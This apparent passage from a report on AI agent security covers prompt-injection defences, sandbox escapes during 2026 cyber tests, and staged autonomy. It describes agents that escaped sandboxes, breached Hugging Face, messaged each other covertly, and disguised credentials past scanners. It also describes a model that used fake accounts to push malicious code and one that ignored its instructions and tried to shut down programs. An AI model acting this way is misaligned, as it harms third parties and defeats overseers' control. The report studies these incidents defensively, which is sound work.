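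Results were much less favourable in a later test, *AutoDojo* (2026), which ran CaMeL on three groups of AgentDojo tasks with several cheaper models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 50.4% to 0.3%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking from 63.2% to 28.1%. Perhaps weaker models struggle to write a correct program for data they can't see. If so, the loss should shrink as models improve.

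The loss also depends on how often attacks happen. An undefended agent does less useful work under attack. When both agents faced the same attacks, it completed 40.1% of the tasks and the CaMeL agent completed 30.8%. A company whose agent constantly reads messages from strangers would therefore lose less by using CaMeL than the 63.2% and 28.1% suggest.

### Three measurements from 2026

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) borrowed the accounting rule that whoever proposes a payment shouldn't also approve it. The agent proposes an action, a program with 17 fixed rules allows or refuses it, another program carries it out, and an auditor reviews the records. Each approval covers one exact action and works once. Jing added this restriction after finding in tests that an agent could get approval for a harmless file, then swap in a different one and run it.

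The benchmark had 313 cases, including 54 ordinary actions and 122 disguised forbidden ones, such as an action that referred to a protected folder by an unusual name. When the agent acted directly, 98.3% of the disguised actions that could run got through. Rules and approvals reduced this to 30.8% without refusing any ordinary actions. Adding an operating-system sandbox reduced it to 7.7%, but 6 of the 54 ordinary actions (11.1%) then failed.

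Most of that loss seems avoidable. Jing traces it to a mismatch between the rules, which let the agent write to a temporary folder, and the sandbox, which didn't. Making the two agree might recover much of the 11.1%. With only 54 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%.

The 7.7% security figure is less reliable than it looks. Jing calculated it from a model of how the sandbox behaves, then ran 94 of the disguised actions for real. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, 5 took effect (7.6%). The two rates nearly match, but those five actions were not the ones the model had predicted. One of them deleted a file on a different drive, where the sandbox restricted writing but not deleting.

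Jing also tried simply instructing three models to get approval before doing anything dangerous, and they let through 94.7% of the disguised actions. That comparison is a bit harsh, because Jing counted a request for approval as if the agent had granted its own request.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) studied agent skills, downloadable packages of instructions and code for a particular kind of work. One skill was described as charting a user's hours of concentrated work, but it also included instructions to send the chart and details of the user's computer to an outside Telegram account. Of 68,312 skills the researchers collected, 6,590 did at least one thing that a user's request hadn't called for.

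SkillScope finds such actions by generating requests that a skill might serve and running each one with and without the suspicious action. A language model judges whether the user would still get what they asked for without the action. If the action is unnecessary or unauthorised, SkillScope attaches a condition to it. The charting skill may still send the chart to Telegram, but only if the user asks it to.

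On 95 skills with excessive actions, the conditions cut occurrences of those actions from 472 to 54, or by 88.56%, and the agent still completed all 249 legitimate tasks. Removing the actions outright reduced the number of completed tasks to 144. A permanent ban will fail some users because the same action, such as sending a chart to Telegram, can be a leak for one user and the intended task for another.

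The perfect score calls for some caution because SkillScope seems to have generated the 249 tasks by the same process it used to write the conditions. The conditions are also mostly sentences in the skill's instructions, so they depend on the agent's model following them. Wu and colleagues report that the model sometimes missed them when there was a lot of other text.

Tu and Tu trained the model itself to use less access. They describe each action with six numbers between 0 and 1, for how far it changes things, runs code, reaches outside, reads secrets, affects a wide area and leaves lasting effects. If $z_{\text{used}}$ holds the highest values the agent reached during a task and $z_{\text{needed}}$ the values that would have been enough, then its excess authority is

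$$\Delta = \max(z_{\text{used}} - z_{\text{needed}},\ 0)$$

with the subtraction done separately for each of the six numbers. Suppose repairing the payment service requires no secrets, and the agent reads a password that scores 0.8. Its excess for secrets is then 0.8. Using less than the task needs scores zero, so the agent gains nothing here by being timid. The training rewarded finished tasks and penalised excess.

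On the researchers' own tasks, training cut a small 4-billion-parameter model's use of excess authority from 4.56% of attempts to 0.79%, and the model also finished more tasks. ToolPrivBench, a harder outside benchmark, gives the agent a weak tool and a powerful one. Either can do the task, but the weak one sometimes fails briefly, like the refused connection that might tempt a coding agent to use an old password. The model chose the more powerful tool in about 45% of cases both before and after training.

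Tu and Tu then trained it on 400 more tasks, half of them in the style of that benchmark. The rate fell from 45.04% to 38.05%, and the model succeeded slightly more often. Adding an instruction to prefer the weaker tool lowered the rate to 26.65%. The training helped, but mainly after the model had practised on similar problems. The main model was also the best of three training runs. Tu and Tu recommend keeping permission checks and sandboxes alongside the training.

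| Restriction | Harmful or excessive actions | Useful work |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, as re-tested in *AutoDojo* | 50.4% → 0.3% of attacks | 63.2% → 28.1% of tasks |
| Jing's rules and approvals | 98.3% → 30.8% of disguised actions | 54 → 54 ordinary actions |
| Jing's rules, approvals and sandbox | 98.3% → 7.7% of disguised actions | 54 → 48 ordinary actions |
| SkillScope's conditions | 472 → 54 excessive actions | 249 → 249 tasks |
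| Plain removal of the same actions | Not reported | 249 → 144 tasks |
| Tu and Tu's extra training | 45.0% → 38.1% of cases | 514 → 533 of 544 cases |

The table shouldn't be used to rank these methods, because each row comes from a different test with its own definition of harm. Within their own tests, Jing's rules, SkillScope's conditions and the extra training all reduced bad actions without reducing useful ones, which counts as full separation. But they left between about 11% (SkillScope) and 84% (the extra training) of the harm in place. Only CaMeL reduced attacks to a fraction of a percent, and it more than halved the work done.

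A company should therefore decide how much usefulness to give up based on how much damage its agent could do. If the agent's worst failure would waste an hour of an engineer's time, the restrictions that don't reduce usefulness are probably enough. For an agent that can send money, an attack success rate of one in ten may be far too high.

### Attackers who adapt and work that can't be planned

Most of these tests use a fixed list of attacks, whereas a real attacker who fails will try something else. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study by 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success close to zero, against attackers who could keep adjusting. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.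 The 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes beat all 12.

This is a problem for any restriction that relies on a model to enforce it. SkillScope's conditions are sentences that the agent has to obey, so an attacker could use a planted instruction to convince the agent that the user did ask for the chart to go to Telegram. Tu and Tu's training makes the model behave better, but an attacker can try to persuade it to behave otherwise. Neither method has been tested against attackers who were free to keep trying.

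Fixed rules should hold up better, because an attacker can't get around them by persuasion. In *AutoDojo*, a second set of attacks on the Gemini agent with CaMeL also succeeded 0.3% of the time. But attackers can look for cases the rules don't cover, such as the second drive in Jing's test. Each gap they find is specific enough for an engineer to close, unlike the weakness of a model that gave in to a clever argument.

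The tests also favour tasks with a clear route. *AgentDyn* (2026) has more open-ended tasks, in which the agent must change course as it learns more. An undefended agent running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, completed about half the tasks under attack on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn. With a defence added, most versions still completed more than 50% of tasks on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn every defended GPT-4o agent did much worse than the undefended one. Many of the defences blocked harmless steps. Meta SecAlign did best, completing about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo and 53.4% on AgentDyn.

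A 2025 paper on design patterns for secure agents, quoted by Willison, argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. It recommends building narrower agents that can do useful work and still resist attack.

Finding the double charges is the kind of open-ended work on which the defences did badly, but only part of it is unpredictable. The engineer can't say which logs and files the agent will need to read, but can be fairly sure that the repair will change only the payment code. So the company could let the agent read widely but write only to that code, provided that someone removes the secrets first and the agent can't send data out. By contrast, the refund agent needs to read only one complaint and one account, but it must be able to move money.

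## What happened when capable agents were run in sandboxes?

Limits on an agent's access work only if the agent can't widen that access by itself. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all found that agents taking tests of hacking skill had broken into or interfered with real systems outside the tests. To measure what the models could do, testers at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had switched off safeguards that released models normally have.

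These cases are poor evidence of how often an agent repairing a payment service would misbehave, because that agent has no instructions to attack anything. They are much better evidence of how sandboxes fail. OpenAI's agents got past a working boundary, while in the other cases the agents could reach the internet from the start.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which an agent must build a working attack from a given software flaw. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of the field, lists a best result of 157 problems solved.

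The sandbox had no direct internet connection. The only outside system it could reach was an internal server that supplied software packages, the ready-made components that most programs depend on. The agents found previously unknown flaws in this server and used them to reach the internet. They also left messages for one another on the server, although they belonged to separate runs and nobody had meant them to communicate. OpenAI's technical report attributes much of the activity to an unreleased research model and some to GPT-5.6 Sol.

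The table follows the reconstruction by Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, which compares the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cases.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet | A team noticed, but the tests continued |
| Late June | Took control of the package server and probed the internal network | Monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, but the tests continued |
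| Early July | Caused the package server to fail | Removed the server, cancelled credentials, then resumed the tests |
| 9 July | Took over a machine that hosted a sandbox and got past the network limits | Did not detect it |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Noticed suspicious activity on 19 July |

The agents ran code on 41 live servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). They took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. Much of this activity took place within 13 hours. They also read 956 secrets held on OpenAI's own systems, and some of these were credentials for the tool behind the June alert.

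The agents were looking for the answers to their test. The cryptographer Matthew Green reports that they searched Hugging Face's internal messages for mentions of their evaluation (Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*).

Hugging Face, the victim, found out about the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and described tens of thousands of automated actions (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack on 20 July, eight weeks after one of its teams had first seen agents on the internet. Constantin quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

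Restrictions on AI capabilities also hindered Hugging Face's investigators. According to Siddik, when they asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack code, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a victim's investigator from an attacker.

OpenAI at first saw the incident mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies because their tasks were hard (*The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*). OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. The agents also rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and some took bigger risks as they spent more effort on reasoning, according to OpenAI findings quoted by Reece (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a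 safe exit" among the causes.

Persistence is useful in ordinary coding work too, but OpenAI's agents had no acceptable way to report that they were stuck.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, and for the details of the attack so that others could study them (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). OpenAI's plan includes tighter network controls, regular automated attacks on its own systems and closer monitoring of its models' reasoning. These measures didn't end the problem immediately, and in September OpenAI paused some training after another agent found a way to contact an outside chatbot, Green reports.

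### An open connection that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations in six of those runs, which made up three incidents.

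Claude's task was to find a piece of secret data on a fictional company's computers. Anthropic had told it that everything was a simulation with no internet access. But the network belonged to Irregular, a company that builds such tests, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left it connected to the internet. Claude didn't have to break out of the sandbox to reach other organisations, and it used only basic techniques against them.

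In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, in transcripts that the first review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic's later assessment covers all four incidents.

| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
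| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations' systems | Attacked after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional one, including several hundred rows of its data | Recognised the company as real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran malicious software it had published, then a security company's database | Considered that it might be on the real internet, decided that it wasn't and continued |
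| Internal research model | One company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic found the January incident about seven months after it happened. It had reached two of the three organisations in the July report, and neither had noticed anything.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't show how often Claude attacked a real system when it had the chance, because the total includes every run in which Claude might have had internet access, whether or not it found any.

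In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had been given false information about its surroundings and had arguably been reasonable to believe it. Anthropic has since withdrawn much of that defence. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards whatever conclusion let it carry on, and that Claude was reckless in pursuing its task.

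The evidence comes from experiments that restarted the models partway through the original runs and changed what they saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real led Mythos 5 to acknowledge possible harm more often, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same tool results one at a time, without the rest of the run, were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the model could read the evidence correctly, but seems to have misread it when the correct reading would have meant giving up.

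Opus 4.7 responded better. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

The research model's decision to stop its attack may have been luck, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the attack. The model had at first looked like the most hopeful case, and Anthropic's July report had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately.

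In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to take a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. A sandbox that relied on the newer models' good behaviour would still fail in nearly a third of such runs.

Google's case is similar, although much less is public. In May, its Gemini model got into the systems of three real organisations during tests that Irregular had also built. The network was supposed to be closed but had an internet connection, according to news reports that Raftari summarises. In one of the three cases, the fictional target again shared its name with a real company. Google says that Gemini treated the sites as part of the test and stopped each time, but only after it had got in.

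Google didn't announce this at first, reportedly because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage, and the public learned of it in September. Google has published no technical report, so nobody outside the company can check why Gemini stopped. Given Anthropic's experience with its research model, Gemini's stopping three times is weak evidence that it would stop again.

### A test with the internet deliberately on

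AISI deliberately left internet access on during its July test, as it usually did in cyber tests at the time. The agents again had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. No technical control confined them to the intended scope of the exercise.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The team reviewed 122 runs of the challenge by several models and found that 10 of them contained a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

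Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 by Mythos 5, about one in five. If those 43 are part of AISI's 122, only one of the 79 runs by other models had the same problem. Every agent had the same open connection, so the difference presumably comes from the models.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer didn't accept it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI acknowledged that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

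It then replayed the situation in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

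A model's statement that it is in a simulation therefore doesn't excuse an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when it comes with such a statement. Newer models behaved better in the replays, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models suspected a test (XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)).

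### Does greater capability weaken a sandbox?

The OpenAI case is direct evidence that a sandbox's strength depends on the agent inside it. The network limits were in place, and they would probably have contained an agent that couldn't find new flaws in the package server. When OpenAI rebuilt the server, the agents found another way through. The same sandbox may therefore be adequate for this year's model but not for next year's, even if nobody changes it.

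In the Anthropic, Google and AISI cases, the agents had no network boundary to weaken. These cases show what agents may do on an open network, but not whether the same agents could have escaped a properly closed one. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test network had been isolated as intended.

The agents' capability still affected how much damage they did. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, as Claude tried one approach after another. The internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets before it got into one. An agent that gave up after ten minutes would probably have done no harm on the same network. Testers may therefore have made similar mistakes with weaker models without noticing, because no harm resulted.

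The payment company could make the same kind of mistake with its old configuration file. A weak agent might have access to the file for a year without finding the password. If the company then switched to a stronger model, the year without accidents would be little evidence that the sandbox was properly closed.

The safeguards the testers had switched off might have limited the harm. OpenAI says the guardrails it uses in its products would have recognised the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. Auto mode, a feature of Claude Code that checks an agent's actions before they run, would have blocked two of them. These results are encouraging for ordinary users, although both companies checked these safeguards against attacks they already knew about.

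One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run to look for sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the most worrying incident. Mythos 5 had mistakenly concluded that the environment was simulated and that no real harm was possible, and the monitor drew the same conclusion from Mythos 5's reasoning.

### Siren: ordinary work in a weak sandbox

All the agents in these incidents had instructions to hack something. Anthropic built a test called Siren to see what happens in more ordinary work (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). It gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something helpful outside it, such as a file, a credential or a simulated internet service.

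In a version based on the payment service, the agent might have to get the tests running after its connection to the test database is refused, with the live database's password just outside the sandbox and reachable through a gap. The agent might be told to hurry or to search for what it needs, but it would never be told to leave the sandbox or given permission to use anything outside it.

Anthropic's Siren test has 26 weakened sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios. All of them run inside a stronger outer sandbox, so an agent that escapes a weak one still can't reach real systems. Siren distinguishes between a model reaching or trying to reach outside the sandbox, using what it finds there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. Only the last counts as misuse in the results below, which come from a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren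 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026).

| Model | Scenarios with misuse |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 | 0.6–1.6% |

The newest models still reached or tried to reach outside the sandbox in 21–32% of scenarios. The two ranges together imply that they misused something in roughly 2–8% of those cases. Newer models have therefore become much better at leaving alone what they find. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, considers the results more reassuring than the headline escape figure suggests.

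That seems fair for misuse, but reaching outside the sandbox can be harmful by itself. An agent that opens a file of customers' payment details to check whether the file is useful has already read those details. If the agent later follows instructions hidden in a prompt injection, the attacker could get them too.

The easiest remedy was to change the model's instructions. Anthropic added a description of the sandbox, stated what was off limits, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. This cut the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by 68–96%, depending on the model, and brought it down to about 2% or less for the newest models. The result fits Anthropic's view that its earlier incidents might not have started if the prompt had made clear which systems were part of the exercise.

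Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting gaps in the sandbox, and had auto mode check each action before it ran. With all three measures, misuse fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. If each model had gone through 1,700 independent scenarios once, zero misuse would still be compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 570. A company whose agents do thousands of similar tasks near its payment records might want something stronger.

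The measures may also make agents less useful, because an agent that stops and reports leaves its task unfinished. When the task needs only a password for the test database, an engineer can supply it in a minute and the company loses very little. The company loses more overnight, when nobody reads the report until morning.

Anthropic cautions that Siren's percentages aren't the odds of an escape in normal use, because Siren deliberately makes leaving the sandbox tempting. Anthropic isn't sure why the newer models improved, but it suspects that training on respecting boundaries helped. According to *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026), Anthropic also cautions that the models may have behaved better because they suspected a test. None of the measures replaces configuring the sandbox properly and fixing its flaws. Siren's sandboxes also don't test what happens when an attacker tries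 to talk the model out of its instructions.

### Poor engineering or stronger agents?

Some people who work on security think ordinary good practice would have prevented most of what happened in these incidents. Testing the network before each run would have revealed the open connection in Irregular's tests. AISI chose to leave its connection open. OpenAI had two clear warnings before the attack on Hugging Face and continued its tests after both. Green adds that when OpenAI rebuilt the package server in July, it didn't fix an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. A commenter on Schneier's post about virtual machines argued that people can contain advanced agents during experiments, and that the experimenters had used the wrong tools and methods.

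Others think this explanation is too reassuring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, accepts that OpenAI's plan contains some good practical measures but thinks the company is wrong to treat the problem as mostly prosaic. He also complains that its report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge what went wrong. Soon after the incident, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications.

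The Trail of Bits study that Schneier quotes, in which an agent repeatedly escaped an ordinary virtual machine, also supports this side. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, written by a container specialist, makes a similar point about containers. The specialist was more surprised by how well agents already combine several flaws into one route. An engineer who judges each flaw minor may therefore still leave a set of flaws that an agent can combine.

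Agents can also affect one another even when each has its own sandbox. OpenAI's agents shared credentials and techniques through the package server, and Green describes them as dividing up the work. When OpenAI wiped the server, the agents set up a new message board on its replacement. They could write to a server they all used, so they didn't need the subtle signals that Lampson worried about in 1973. Reece thinks the messages may also have encouraged agents to keep working on tasks that none of them could solve alone.

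Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents in separate sandboxes, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

The company should expect about one escape if the agents can't communicate, but if they can, the first agent to find a way out can tell the other 999. An accurate estimate for a single sandbox could therefore badly understate the danger. Green also cites work by OpenAI showing that models will pass on a prompt injection that copies itself from one agent to the next, though nobody had yet seen one outside research.

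Smaller sandboxes best address the worry about virtual machines. In the same Trail of Bits study, the agent attacked Firecracker, a virtual machine designed for security with very few features. It froze the machine by exploiting flaws already fixed in newer kernel versions, but it didn't escape. A passage of the study quoted under Schneier's post says that the agent might have succeeded with more time, and recommends limiting how long agents run and giving each one a fresh environment.

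One of the flaws in the ordinary virtual machine was in a feature that only early-2000s versions of Windows needed, according to a maintainer quoted by another commenter. Removing a feature like that makes escape harder without making a modern coding agent less useful.

The engineering explanation seems mostly right about 2026, since either closing a connection or responding promptly to the first warning would probably have prevented every known break-in described here. It is less convincing as a forecast, because engineers will have to keep raising the standard as agents improve. An ordinary virtual machine was good practice until agents began escaping from it, and engineers will sometimes learn that the standard was too low only after an escape.

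Stronger sandboxes also don't solve the confused deputy problem. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, describes an agent that was allowed to use a gym's booking system but acted on the wrong person's reservation. CoSAI also expects agents to probe their containers, so it considers the problem more than operational.

The safest arrangement for the payment company would be to copy the software packages into a fresh, minimal virtual machine and give the coding agent no network connection. The agent would have no package server to attack and nowhere to leave messages for other agents. But it would have to stop and ask whenever it needed a package that nobody had copied in.

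## How is autonomy granted in stages?

An agent that has to stop for every missing package is safe but slow, and its owner will probably want to loosen the rules after a few good weeks. Staged autonomy means loosening them deliberately, in steps. Each step can increase or expand one of four things: how much the agent does before a person approves it, what the agent can access, who may use the model, and how capable a model the developer builds. The payment company controls the first two. The model's developer controls the last and usually decides who may use the model.

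### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as something a developer chooses, even for a very capable agent. They define five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | The user's role | What happens when the payment service charges customers twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The engineer leads the search and asks the agent to explain a file or suggest a line of code |
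| 2 | Collaborator | The two share a plan and divide the work, and the engineer can take over any step |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the engineer which explanation looks likelier |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck, needs a password or wants to install the repair |
| 5 | Observer | The agent finds the fault and installs the repair, while the engineer can only read the log or switch it off |

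A strong model is useful at every level, so switching to a better one isn't in itself a reason to move up a level. A weak agent can run at level 5 if the job is simple enough, such as rerunning the tests every night.

At level 4, either the model or the company has to decide which actions are serious enough to need approval. If the model decides, the engineer's protection depends on the model's judgement. The company can avoid this by listing the actions in the harness, such as installing code, changing live records and sending money. Even then, the step from level 4 to level 5 may change the risk very little. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

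They also propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, with evidence that it stays at or below that level. The outside body would then run its own private tests. If the payment company later gave its agent a tool for changing databases, the certificate would lapse until somebody had checked the agent again.

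Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent on a set of tasks with no human involvement, then adding more in each round until it passes. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level. An agent whose harness blocks it until someone approves would fail the first round, as it should. But a weak agent that never asks for anything could fail it too, and would then look less autonomous than it is. The test therefore seems to bring back some of the confusion between autonomy and capability that the levels were meant to remove.

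### Trust in a skill

A single autonomy level for a whole agent is imprecise, because the agent may be excellent at reading logs and poor at judging complaints. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) instead assigns trust to each skill separately, in one of four stages: shadow, assist, autonomous-sampled and full.

Suppose the payment company wants its agent to refund customers who paid twice. In the shadow stage, the agent reads the complaint and drafts a refund but can't send money, and staff handle the case as usual. In the assist stage, a member of staff approves each draft and the agent sends it. Once the skill reaches the autonomous-sampled stage, the agent sends refunds immediately and somebody checks a few later. In the full stage, it sends all of them and the company relies on an audit afterwards.

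Suppose the agent handles 400 refunds a week, averaging £30, and gets 1% of them wrong. If checking one takes two minutes, approving them all takes staff more than 13 hours a week, while checking one in 20 takes 40 minutes. If staff who approve every refund would catch three of the four wrong ones, moving to sampling would let through roughly three more a week, costing the company about £90. The company would probably accept that to save more than 12 hours of work.

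Checking only a sample of changes would be reckless for the charging code, because one bad change could charge every customer twice before anyone looked at the sample. So the team might trust the same agent more with some kinds of changes than with others.

| Skill | Stage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the tests on made-up payments | Full | A mistake wastes a few minutes |
| Refund a duplicate charge under £50 | Autonomous-sampled | Mistakes are small and usually recoverable |
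| Change the charging code | Assist | One mistake can reach every customer |
| Delete live payment records | Shadow | Nobody may be able to undo it |

Under Larsen and Moghaddam's rules, only a person can raise a skill's level. A fixed program can lower it after a serious failure, and the language model can't edit it. Some actions, such as large refunds, always need approval, however well the agent has done elsewhere. Ordinary code outside the model checks the level just before an action runs, so a prompt injection can't override the check.

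Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge a large gap in that check. The check confirms that the agent may make refunds, but not that a particular refund is going to the right account, so it doesn't solve the confused deputy problem. The levels also limit only what the agent does, so it can still read anything in the shared files, and they don't restrict dangerous combinations of skills. Larsen and Moghaddam haven't tested the scheme, and they leave open what record a skill needs before it moves up a level.

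### OpenAI's three stages

Companies that build models have also begun to divide their development and use into stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release. OpenAI tightened its rules for all three after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The details below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

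| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, internal messages, source code and company systems | The model's alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Release | Whatever its customers connect it to | Alignment, filters and investigation afterwards |

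Between stages, a safety review examines both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI says it will stop training or cancel the release if the evidence is insufficient.

In the research stage, OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment to prevent harm. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training. These models also do a huge amount of work that nobody watches step by step. In one case, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematics problem. Models at this stage therefore have a great deal of autonomy but, if the isolation holds, very little access.

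OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch for research work that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If the switch fails, the output stops anyway. A faster switch would shorten only the delay after someone decides to stop the model. When an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot in September, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to 日本時事新聞.

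OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for a checkpoint within the research stage as well. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of the most advanced reinforcement learning runs. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that safety cases for AI training can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation and nuclear power.

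The move to staff use is the biggest jump in access, because the model leaves its isolated environment and starts doing real work among OpenAI's own code and messages. Before this move, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work. Afterwards, it monitors everything the model produces and watches especially for data leaving the company. Staff must normally run the coding agent with an automatic reviewer that sends risky actions back to them.

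Public release adds a different danger, because some customers will try to make the model do harm. Before release, OpenAI runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and re-examines alerts from staff use. Staff use therefore serves as a trial for public release as well as benefiting OpenAI. The trial is itself risky, because an agent that misbehaves during it is already close to the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its models.

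### Moving back a stage

A staged scheme is only useful if its owner is willing to withdraw autonomy already granted. OpenAI did so in 2026 with a model built to work alone for very long periods (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). The model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI then gave some of its staff limited, monitored access to it.

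This model often kept trying when it reached the edge of its sandbox, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and reported back. In one test, staff told it to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps and to post the results only to an internal Slack channel. The task came from a public contest whose instructions were to submit results to a public website. The model followed the contest's instructions instead. It spent an hour finding a way past the sandbox, then submitted its work. In another case, it disguised a credential to get it past a scanner and openly wrote that it was doing so.

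OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, so it withdrew the model from staff use. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions during long jobs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole job and can pause it. Checking one action at a time hadn't been enough, because steps that each looked acceptable could together produce a result no one would have approved.

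Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. That rating seems too low for at least one of them, a command to shut down every program the model had permission to stop. The command did no damage only because it timed out before it ran.

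OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks. This is a fairly good example of staging working as intended, since few people had access while OpenAI learned what the model would do. But withdrawing a model can't undo what it has already done. OpenAI quickly closed the contest submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries credit the method. A better way to train a small model harmed nobody, but a published password would have spread just as easily.

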